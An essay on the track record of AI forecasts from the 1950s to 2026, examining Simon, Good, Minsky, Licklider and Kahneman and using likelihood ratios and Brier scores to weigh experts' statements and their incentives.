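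The poll has problems too. It seems to have offered only five answers, so, as Grace notes, someone who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Nobody appears to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article gives few details about the method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The sample could also be unrepresentative if the respondents were mostly his acquaintances. But the poll covers several times as many people as all the other known predictions from before 1980 combined.

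Muehlhauser found few public statements by doubters. The great majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of how long human-level AI would take, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The main exception he found was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who attended the 1956 conference that launched AI as a field. Shannon argued in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had an easily described function. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation was then probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's, so readers at the time could have found a respected sceptic.

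John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, also disagreed with the optimists. He opened a 1961 lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of the AI programs of the day. John McCarthy, one of the leading AI researchers, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM computer of the time, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce challenged the lack of a deadline by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

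### The prediction that Minsky denied making

The most quoted early forecast may be partly or wholly invented. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach wrote that he checked this with other researchers, that many thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

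By that account, Minsky expected human-level AI by 1978, his more cautious colleagues expected it by about 1985, and all of them were badly wrong. But Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made it up.

There are good reasons to distrust the article. In its opening scene, Darrach follows the robot down a corridor and watches it find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll up and knock a block off. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, later said that his team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him, and that many direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach claimed that the robot, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions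 from Earth, but it could barely get along a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald".

Even so, Minsky may have said something close to it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and begged him not to use one unless Minsky said it three times. In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981, long after the early optimism had faded, so Minsky's own memory is not decisive either.

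It would be unfair to judge Minsky by the deadline in the *Life* quotation. Leaving it out does not improve his record much, however, because nobody disputes that he made the 1967 statement, and its deadline of one generation passed long ago.

The quotation still circulates. The *Marvin Minsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, lists it as a closed case with a predicted arrival of 1978. Another line may have changed as people repeated it. *Life* quoted Minsky as saying that if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets", but gave no date for this. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as saying that within ten years they "won't even keep us as pets", which sounds like a failed forecast.

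Bold failures are also more entertaining than cautious successes, so people have more reason to repeat them. A reader who knows early AI only through its notorious mistakes cannot tell how often its researchers were wrong, because that would require also counting the predictions that came true and the forgotten ones.

### What speakers stand to gain

Speakers also have reasons of their own to make a prediction or keep quiet. Their incentives affect the likelihood ratio, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that any informed speaker has a 60% chance of believing in human-level AI by 2040 if it is coming, and a 40% chance if it is not. A perfectly honest statement of that belief has a ratio of 1.5, like the psychologist's in the earlier example. An executive at an AI company might say it 90% of the time when believing it and 70% of the time when not, because the prediction attracts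 investors. The chance of hearing it from the executive is then:

- if human-level AI is coming: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.82
- if it is not: (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.78

The ratio falls to 1.05. The table does the same sum for other speakers, with invented percentages and a reader who starts at 30%.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if they believe it | Chance of saying it if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
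|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scholar with nothing at stake | 100% | 0% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Company executive | 90% | 70% | 1.05 | 31% |
| Author of a book that predicts it | 95% | 30% | 1.23 | 35% |
| Someone who would lose by saying it | 20% | 0% | 1.5 | 39% |

Agreement within a company also partly reflects who applied, because a person who thinks human-level AI is centuries away is less likely to take a job building it. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers this explanation for the early dates that AGI researchers give. She also considers whether they are overoptimistic about their own projects or know more than everyone else. She could not tell from the data which explanation was right. If they do know more, their beliefs should get a higher ratio than 1.5, which could make up for some of the bias.

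The executive's opposite statement would be much better evidence. If an executive who has every reason to promise human-level AI by 2040 says that it won't come by then, and would say so only if they believed it, a reader who had put the chance at 30% should lower it to 22%. Warnings from a company that its product may be dangerous are harder to interpret, because they may put off customers and invite regulation but also advertise how powerful the product is.

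Academics' need for funding can also affect what they say publicly. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In it, the AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, he and his colleagues had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Concerns about funding can also make researchers more guarded. At a 1972 conference in Italy, Michie, McCarthy and others discussed the social effects of machine intelligence, and participants said it was too early to speculate about them. Powell (2023) argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to their funding helped shape what they said.

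A book gives its author a reason to keep defending a claim after losing confidence in it. This applies to sceptics as much as to optimists, since a book about what machines will never do can sell as well as one predicting their success. A reader can check whether the author held the view before having a book to sell. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, published his criticism of AI in a 1965 report, seven years before he expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. Sales of the book can't explain why he first came to that view, though they could help explain why he kept to it.

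People who speak against their own interest are more likely to mean what they say. But their ratio in the table is only equal to the honest scholar's, because a sincere statement is no better evidence than the belief behind it. The ratio could be higher if the risk to themselves made people wait to speak until they were very sure, and if their strongest convictions were also their most accurate.

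Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known recent case. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In May 2023 he left Google, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. DiMarco (2023), who writes about computing at the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, says Hinton is devoting his retirement to thinking about what AI means for humanity.

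Hinton's decision to leave a well-paid job at Google so that he could speak freely is a good sign that he was sincere. He gave up less than a younger researcher would have, since he was 75, and his warnings brought him a much larger audience. His resignation is also better evidence about his fear of AI than about his forecast. Warnings of danger could harm Google, but the claim that machines will soon be smarter than people makes his own work in helping to invent them look more important, whether or not he works there.

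Hinton's change of mind is better evidence about timing than his resignation. He said in 2023 that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer did. He resembles the converted sceptic in the earlier example, whose statement had a ratio of 5, but his ratio is probably lower because he had believed in neural networks for decades and so changed his view less than someone who thought they would never work. Many other researchers were impressed by the same language models at about the same time. A reader who has already taken those models into account should give Hinton's reaction extra weight only if he saw something in them that others had missed.

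## How have the predictions of Herbert Simon and I. J. Good aged?

Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good both made predictions about machines with dates that have now passed. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted four developments by 1967. Good made four guesses between 1959 and 1970 about when an extremely intelligent machine would exist. Most of their forecasts are precise enough to score, which is unusual for statements about AI from that period.

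### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory's work. Simon and Newell had prepared the speech together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

They argued that computers were about to move beyond problems like factory scheduling. Scheduling is a well-structured problem, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, has to find the right wording, which no formula can produce. Simon told his audience that computers had begun to solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options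 without guaranteeing an answer. According to extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he based the four predictions on the programs already running and the pace of research. He also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

Richard Bellman, a mathematician well known in operations research, objected to the predictions. Simon and Newell replied in their *Letter to the Editor* (1958), where they summarized his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered the three charges in turn. So within months, the journal's readers could weigh the forecast against his objections.

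### A computer as chess champion

The best known of the four predictions is that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1957 Simon could point to one program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that played chess at a basic level. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought.

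Simon's chess prediction failed by a wide margin. By 1967, Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had entered human tournaments and played about as well as an ordinary club player.

Some AI researchers remained optimistic. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. John McCarthy took the other side, and several colleagues later joined him. Levy was much easier to beat than the world champion, but according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat the leading program, CHESS 4.7, in Toronto and won the bet. Unlike most forecasters, Levy could judge the programs' strength by playing through their games. But a decade later programs were beating some of the top players, and in 1989 Deep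 Thought beat Levy 4–0.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, whom most players regarded as world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Simon's prediction thus came true 40 years after his speech and 30 years after his deadline. Deep Blue won an exhibition match, not the title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that kept computers out. Others objected that six games were too few to prove much, especially as IBM refused a rematch. That objection no longer mattered after 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

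One reason for the delay is that chess gets harder very quickly as a program looks further ahead. A typical middle-game position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move ahead for each side means considering 35 × 35, or about 1,200, lines of play. Looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 1.5 million, and three means 1.8 billion. So a program that plays tolerably by looking a little way ahead can't become champion with slightly more effort. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser also quotes, uses the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating success with a simple system as the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

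Simon and Newell expected a chess program to use heuristics to discard most possible moves, as a human master does. Deep Blue contained a good deal of chess knowledge, but it also needed special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. The prediction therefore came true largely through a kind of brute force that they had not relied on in their speech.

### An important new theorem

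Simon and Newell's best-supported prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was neater than Russell and Whitehead's. But the program was working through a list of theorems that people had already proved.

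Another early computer proof impressed Good, who described it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). It shows that a triangle AOB with two equal sides, OA and OB, also has two equal angles. Most schoolbooks prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle. The computer's proof instead compares the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. The two match side for side, so their angles must match as well. Good thought some computer proofs were better than those the programmers would have found themselves. This one was elegant, but the Greek mathematician Pappus had used the same argument in the fourth century.

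In 1966, before the deadline, a program called SAM V proved a small result in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, and a mathematician working with the program realized that the result settled a published conjecture. The theorem was new but hardly important, so the prediction still failed.

How late the prediction was depends on how strictly a reader takes the words "discover" and "important". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. The theorem was important, but the two men devised the argument and used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. EQP found the proof by itself after about eight days of searching, and the proof was short enough for others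 to check. The prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture was important enough, though many mathematicians would consider it a minor question.

Results from 2025 and 2026 make a stronger case, but some have been checked more thoroughly than others. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. Anyone who does the algebra can confirm that the new method works. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains the list of these problems soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print.

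The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is undoubtedly important, but Alpöge and Claude worked on it together, so a strict reader could say that the computer did not discover it alone. The Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's systems resolved in May 2026 may fit Simon's wording better, since it was well known and the systems appear to have done more of the work. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, too many for mathematicians to have read closely by the end of the year, so any that nobody outside the company has checked are best treated as provisional.

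Even without these provisional results, a fair reader would probably say the prediction had come true by the end of 2026, at most 59 years late.

### Music that critics value

Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". He based this on the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had programmed to compose a string quartet, partly by following old rules of counterpoint. Simon relied on someone else's opinion of the result, telling his audience that a competent judge had found it "aesthetically interesting".

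On a generous reading, this prediction came true on time. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate the notes of several pieces, which musicians still perform. But Xenakis had designed the mathematical rules, chosen the instruments and edited the output, so critics who admired the pieces were mainly admiring his work.

The composer David Cope later had his program do much more of the work, analysing a composer's scores and producing new pieces in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard one piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music there. Most listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. This is good evidence that the program could imitate Bach, but the listeners were not critics, and Cope chose which of its many pieces people heard.

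Simon did not specify which critics had to approve or how much help the computer could have. Depending on which critics and how much help one allows, the prediction came true within five years, within forty years, or at some later point that nobody can date.

### Psychology written as programs

The last of the four predictions was about Simon's own subject, psychology. In the published version, he said that within ten years psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like. The extract on Conversable Economist ends at "qualitative statements". That omission makes the prediction almost certain to come true, because most theories in psychology already consisted of qualitative statements.

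In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a person handles a particular task and identify the mental processes involved and the mechanisms that carry them out. A program can do this more exactly than a verbal theory. Researchers can give a program and a student the same problem, ask the student to think aloud, and compare the two step by step. If the program tries things in a different order from the student, the theory is wrong somewhere.

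By 1967 psychologists had taken up the comparison between minds and computers, but few had written programs. Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, published that year, described thinking as information processing, but he considered existing programs far too simple to explain the human mind. Newell kept working towards the original goal, and Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace his work from the Logic Theorist to Soar, a program intended as the basis for a single theory of all human thought. Soar and its rivals have been influential, but they never displaced theories stated in words or statistics.

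Language models have revived the idea. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialized models did in almost every experiment. Critics doubt that a program that predicts behaviour without explaining it is a theory. Even if Centaur counts, it is one theory among thousands, so this prediction has not come true after 69 years.

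### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the full passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon expects people to keep many kinds of work, though writers on AI often quote the line as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does payroll a hundred times as fast as a clerk and operates an excavator twice as well as a driver. A firm with only a few machines gains most by using them for payroll and leaving the excavator to the driver. Simon thought people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage. He listed manual work in rough surroundings, operating some machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact with customers.

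The passage shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment. It does less to qualify his claim about what machines would be able to do, since comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything. Simon himself separated the two claims, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". Taken literally, the capability claim was badly wrong, because no computer in 1980 could do more than a small part of human work.

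Simon's prediction about the effect on jobs held up much better. In 1980 people still drove the excavators and served the customers, but mostly because no machine could do those jobs at all, which is a simpler reason than the one Simon gave. Problem solving now looks like the weakest item on his list, since AI has advanced further in mathematics than in moving around a building site.

### "A highly successful exercise in futurology"

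In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons.

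The predictions were a failure when judged by their dates. Simon gave no probabilities, but if "will" meant 95% and all four had failed by 1967, his Brier score is 0.90. If the music prediction came true in time, the score improves to 0.68. Giving each prediction a 50% chance would have scored 0.25 in either case.

Simon could reply that he was right about the direction, since computers did become the best chess players and did prove new theorems. This defence ignores his dates, but it has some merit because the direction was in dispute at the time. Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists had denied that thinking machines were feasible when Alan Turing published his article on them in 1950. Someone who ignored Simon's dates but accepted the rest would have had more accurate expectations about chess and mathematics than someone who believed those scientists. The defence doesn't work for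 Simon's psychology prediction, which was about the form most theories would take.

Simon's reasons support the direction of his predictions better than the date. A program that proves a simple theorem is evidence that computers can prove theorems, but it does not show how long harder ones will take. Simon named a date without any measure of progress that he could extend to 1967. The date was the most useful part of the predictions for his audience of planners and managers. Anyone who prepared for computers to solve most executives' problems by the late 1960s would have wasted a lot of money.

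Simon was unusually well placed to see the difficulty. Before he worked on computers, he had studied how limits on information and computation restrict human decisions, especially in organizations, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. McCarthy, who had shared much of the early optimism, was more willing to admit the mistake. Muehlhauser reports that McCarthy said in 2006 that the 1956 conference had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

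### How Good's date moved

I. J. Good broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War and made his name as a statistician. He forecast a far more powerful machine than Simon did, but he worded his forecasts more carefully.

In a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), Good guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He saw the huge number of neurons in the brain as a reason to doubt an early date, but he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also thought engineers could choose good designs deliberately, while evolution was wasteful and blind.

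In his 1962 essay, Good guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion. He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Isaac Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance far faster than ever before. Good introduced the date with "For what it is worth" and admitted that he might be wrong.

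I. J. Good gave the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people could, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades. Muehlhauser quotes Good's date in that paper as "c. 1994 ± 10".

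| Year stated | What Good expected | Year predicted | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972–1989) | 20 (13–30) |
| 1962 | Machines that transform science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984–2004) | 24 (14–34) |

Good's central date for the machine moved fifteen years later in the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. His 1965 and 1970 forecasts are compatible, because someone whose best guess is 1994 should also think the machine will probably exist by 2000. Most of the change therefore came between 1962 and 1965. The comparison is rough, since Good described the machine differently each time. In 1959, however, he said that a mechanical brain would probably not be really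 useful until it was nearly good enough to start the intelligence explosion, so he seems to have expected a useful machine and one that could start the explosion at about the same time.

No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2004, the last year in any of Good's predicted ranges, and none exists at the end of 2026. Good's definition requires a machine to be far ahead of people in every intellectual activity. The best systems rival leading mathematicians but still fail at much ordinary office work.

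The 1959 forecast can no longer turn out to be right, but its condition makes it harder to score. If nobody builds a really useful artificial brain by 2059, the forecast is void. If somebody does, or if today's AI already counts, the forecast was wrong, because the machine came long after 1989.

Good did much better on how such machines would work. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts running at once. It would learn partly through reward and punishment and would need to be very good with ordinary language. Today's leading AI systems fit that description closely, though he was wrong to suggest that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Claude Shannon had a better sense of the timing. In 1963 he called the study of artificial neural networks important in the long run but did not expect spectacular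 results within a decade or two unless neuroscience made a breakthrough.

In 1962 Good also described what might happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling. Machines would be extremely useful for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would look uninspired next to that of gifted people. He thought this probably wouldn't happen, but it describes the chatbots of 2023 well and was a better forecast than any of his dates. By 2026 AI had passed that ceiling in mathematics.

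### Licklider's "10 or 500" years

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was much less certain about dates than Simon or Good. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) he proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He distinguished this from heavily automated systems in which the remaining people mainly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate.

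Licklider cited an estimate by a study group for the US Air Force that machines alone could not do much thinking of military importance until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen years to use it, but Licklider added, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". Counting from 1960, the partnership could therefore end at any time between 1975 and 2465.

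Licklider's range of nearly five centuries is very unlikely to be wrong, but it gives almost no information about when machines will be able to think alone. He did not need a narrower range, because his advice to build tools for people and computers to work together made sense whether the partnership lasted ten years or several centuries. Simon's four predictions and Good's best guesses were useful for planning only if their dates were about right.

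In 1965 Good agreed with Licklider that, until an ultraintelligent machine was built, people and machines working very closely together would perhaps produce the best intellectual work. Such a partnership proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude did far more than the routine work that Licklider left to computers.

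## What did Daniel Kahneman say about AI, and has it held up?

Daniel Kahneman is probably the best modern case for testing how much weight to give an outsider's statements about AI. He knew as much as anyone about the errors in human judgement, and he talked about AI often enough between 2017 and 2022 for a reader to work out what he meant. Most people know only one of these statements, a line from a 2021 newspaper interview. He died in March 2024, aged 90, before much of the recent progress in AI.

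### From a board game to a wise robot

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* divides thought into System 1, which is quick and automatic (2 + 2), and System 2, which is slow and takes effort (17 × 24). In January 2017 he told a small gathering that Go depends mainly on System 1. A machine therefore seemed to have copied intuition, which he considered much harder to program than logic. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports that he saw the same happening in medical diagnosis and expected companies to have software to help them judge a proposed merger.

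He went much further that September at a conference of economists, in remarks later published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019). He saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do, and doubted that much of what people do would stay beyond computers. A novelist planning a book about a love triangle between two people and a robot had asked him how the robot would differ from the people. Kahneman answered that it would be better at statistical reasoning, have much more emotional intelligence, and be wiser. He could also imagine many old people preferring care from a friendly robot to care from their own children.

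Kahneman disclaimed expertise in AI on this occasion, but only in passing. He began by admitting that he had not understood most of the previous day's talks, and he called himself "an outsider" while discussing how machine learning might suggest new theories in psychology. He did not qualify his claims about robots in this way, and he introduced one of them with "Undoubtedly". Joshua Gans, one of the organizers, wrote in *Kahneman on AI versus Humans*, a post on Digitopoly, that Kahneman had "definite opinions on the subject".

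MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* reports that Kahneman, interviewed on stage by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in April 2018, said people and machines could work together "provided that machines have the last word". A banker might overrule a program that had approved a loan to someone just arrested for fraud, but Kahneman thought such cases were rare and that people overrule machines far too often. MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018) reports that he considered human bias a bigger risk than algorithmic bias because people can trace and analyse an algorithm. He also expected robots to gain emotional intelligence very quickly once they were in people's homes. His reason, in the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* reprints, was that all robots can learn whatever one of them learns.

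That November he called the idea that machines will always need human partners "an illusion". He gave the example of chess, where teams of grandmasters and programs had once been stronger than programs alone but no longer were. But when his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether driverless cars might get stuck on the last 1% of difficult situations, Kahneman said this was a technical problem he could not evaluate, according to the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018).

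By January 2020 he sounded more cautious. In the *Daniel Kahneman* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, as a kind of System 1 that could match patterns but could not reason or represent cause and effect. He thought its achievements would be marvellous but limited until somebody solved that. He said that AI was "very far from" general intelligence and that predictions about the next thirty years were silly. He also admitted that his research had "contributed nothing" to understanding how complex different problems are. In a debate that December, he qualified the comparison with System 1 because the human version covers much more than the machine's, according to a viewer's notes in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (gigasquid, 2020).

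### "Clearly AI is going to win"

Kahneman's famous line about AI, "clearly, AI is going to win [against human intelligence]. It's not even close," comes from an interview in the *Observer* of 16 May 2021 (Adams, *Daniel Kahneman*, 2021). Kahneman had said that AI might one day have far better business judgement than human leaders, and Adams asked whether this could produce a populist backlash. "I have learned never to make forecasts," Kahneman replied, adding that he certainly couldn't make them and wasn't sure anyone could. He then said that people would very likely struggle to adapt to a technology that was improving so fast, and a few sentences later he said that AI would win.

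The newspaper added the words in square brackets. Kahneman may well have meant them, since he had said much the same in 2017, but he may have meant the contest between AI and business leaders that he had just described. Either way, he gave no date and did not say what winning would involve, so nobody can check whether his prediction was right.

The *Observer* put the line about winning in its headline and left out the remark about forecasts. Four days later, a headline listed in NDTV's *Augmented Human* archive read "AI Is Going to Win Against Human Intelligence, Nobel Laureate Daniel Kahneman Says". The *Observer* had added "against human intelligence" in brackets to explain the quote, but this headline dropped the brackets and attributed those words to Kahneman. Futurism's *Not With a Whimper, But a "Duh"* said he expected an "absolute blowout".

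He gave the interview to promote *Noise*, a book about unreliable human judgement he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The claim that machines judge better than people helps sell such a book, but he had said so in public nearly four years before it came out, so publicity does not explain why he believed it.

Kahneman and Klein had set out conditions for trusting an intuition, and nobody meets them on this question. Kahneman's refusal to forecast was consistent with those conditions. By the same standard, the word "clearly" should not have made anyone more confident in his claim.

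He held the same view afterwards. In CERN's 2021 podcast *Fast and slow AI*, he said he found it difficult to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans would be essential. He finally gave a timeframe in August 2022, when he said in Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022) that AI able to evaluate business proposals at least as well as a chief executive "may happen in a decade or two". The published English is a translation from Portuguese, so single words such as "may" should not be given too much weight.

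### A noisy computer made of meat

Kahneman explained his reasons most fully in 2017. He regarded the brain as a computer made of meat, with "no magic" in it, so he thought a machine with enough data should eventually be able to do whatever a brain can. He also considered human judgement a low standard to beat, because people are biased, take too narrow a view, and give different answers to the same question on different days, all faults a machine could avoid. Finally, AI was improving faster than its researchers had expected.

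The comparison with a computer, which some philosophers reject, supports only the claim that a machine could surpass human intelligence. Engineers might need ten years or a thousand to build one.

His point about human inconsistency, which he called noise, is stronger than it may seem. When people estimate a number, their average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

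Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the answers around that average. Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $100,000, and a firm's underwriters charge $90,000 on average with a standard deviation of $20,000. In thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A program that always charges $90,000 has a squared error of 10² = 100. The program has the same bias and no more information than the underwriters, but its consistency removes four fifths of the squared error.

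This explains a finding that Kahneman called fundamental. Researchers asked clinicians to make many predictions about patients, then wrote a simple equation to predict what each clinician would say. The equation predicted the patients' outcomes better than the clinician it was modeled on.

### What seventy years of research supports

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with a book in 1954. He collected about twenty studies in which a professional and a statistical formula had used the same information to predict something, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The professionals never did better than the formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl, covered 136 studies, and the formula was almost always at least as good as the professional.

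*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. According to lecture notes titled *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, the formula did clearly better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the professional did better in eight. Training and experience made no measurable difference to the professionals' accuracy. Professionals who had interviewed the person fell further behind the formula. In the eight studies where professionals did better, they had received more data than the formula.

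*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 mental health studies, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

This is excellent evidence for Kahneman's advice that organizations should replace human judgement with a formula where they can, but much weaker evidence that machines will outdo the human mind. In nearly half of the studies, people and formulas tied. The formulas were often weighted sums that a clerk could work out on paper, and people had already decided what to predict, chosen the relevant facts and collected them. People seem to be fairly good at gathering information but poor at combining it, and the studies tested only how well it was combined.

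### Does human weakness say anything about the speed of machines?

The evidence that human judgement is poor was already strong in 1954 and has changed little since, while AI has gone through early excitement, long periods of disappointment and then very rapid progress. Evidence that stayed the same throughout cannot help predict whether machines will overtake people in 2030 or in 2100. Kahneman would presumably have called people "noisy thinkers" in either case, so as evidence about the date, his remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

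People's weaknesses might still help predict which tasks machines will take over first. This approach worked well for simple formulas, which matched or beat clinicians decades before computers could recognize objects in photographs. It has worked less well for recent AI, which has advanced furthest in mathematics, where experts seldom disagree about whether a proof is correct. Progress there seems to have depended more on how easily a computer can check an answer than on how badly people do the task.

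Only Kahneman's remark about unexpected progress bears directly on how fast AI is progressing, and he was relying on other people for it. He told the economists that experts had expected AI to need ten years to win at Go, and that it had taken less time "by an order of magnitude". In the rough transcript in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*, he said it took eight months. The best-known ten-year estimate came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, in *Wired* in May 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 22 months later, so progress was about five times as fast as Coulom had estimated. Kahneman was right that experts had been surprised, but he exaggerated by how much.

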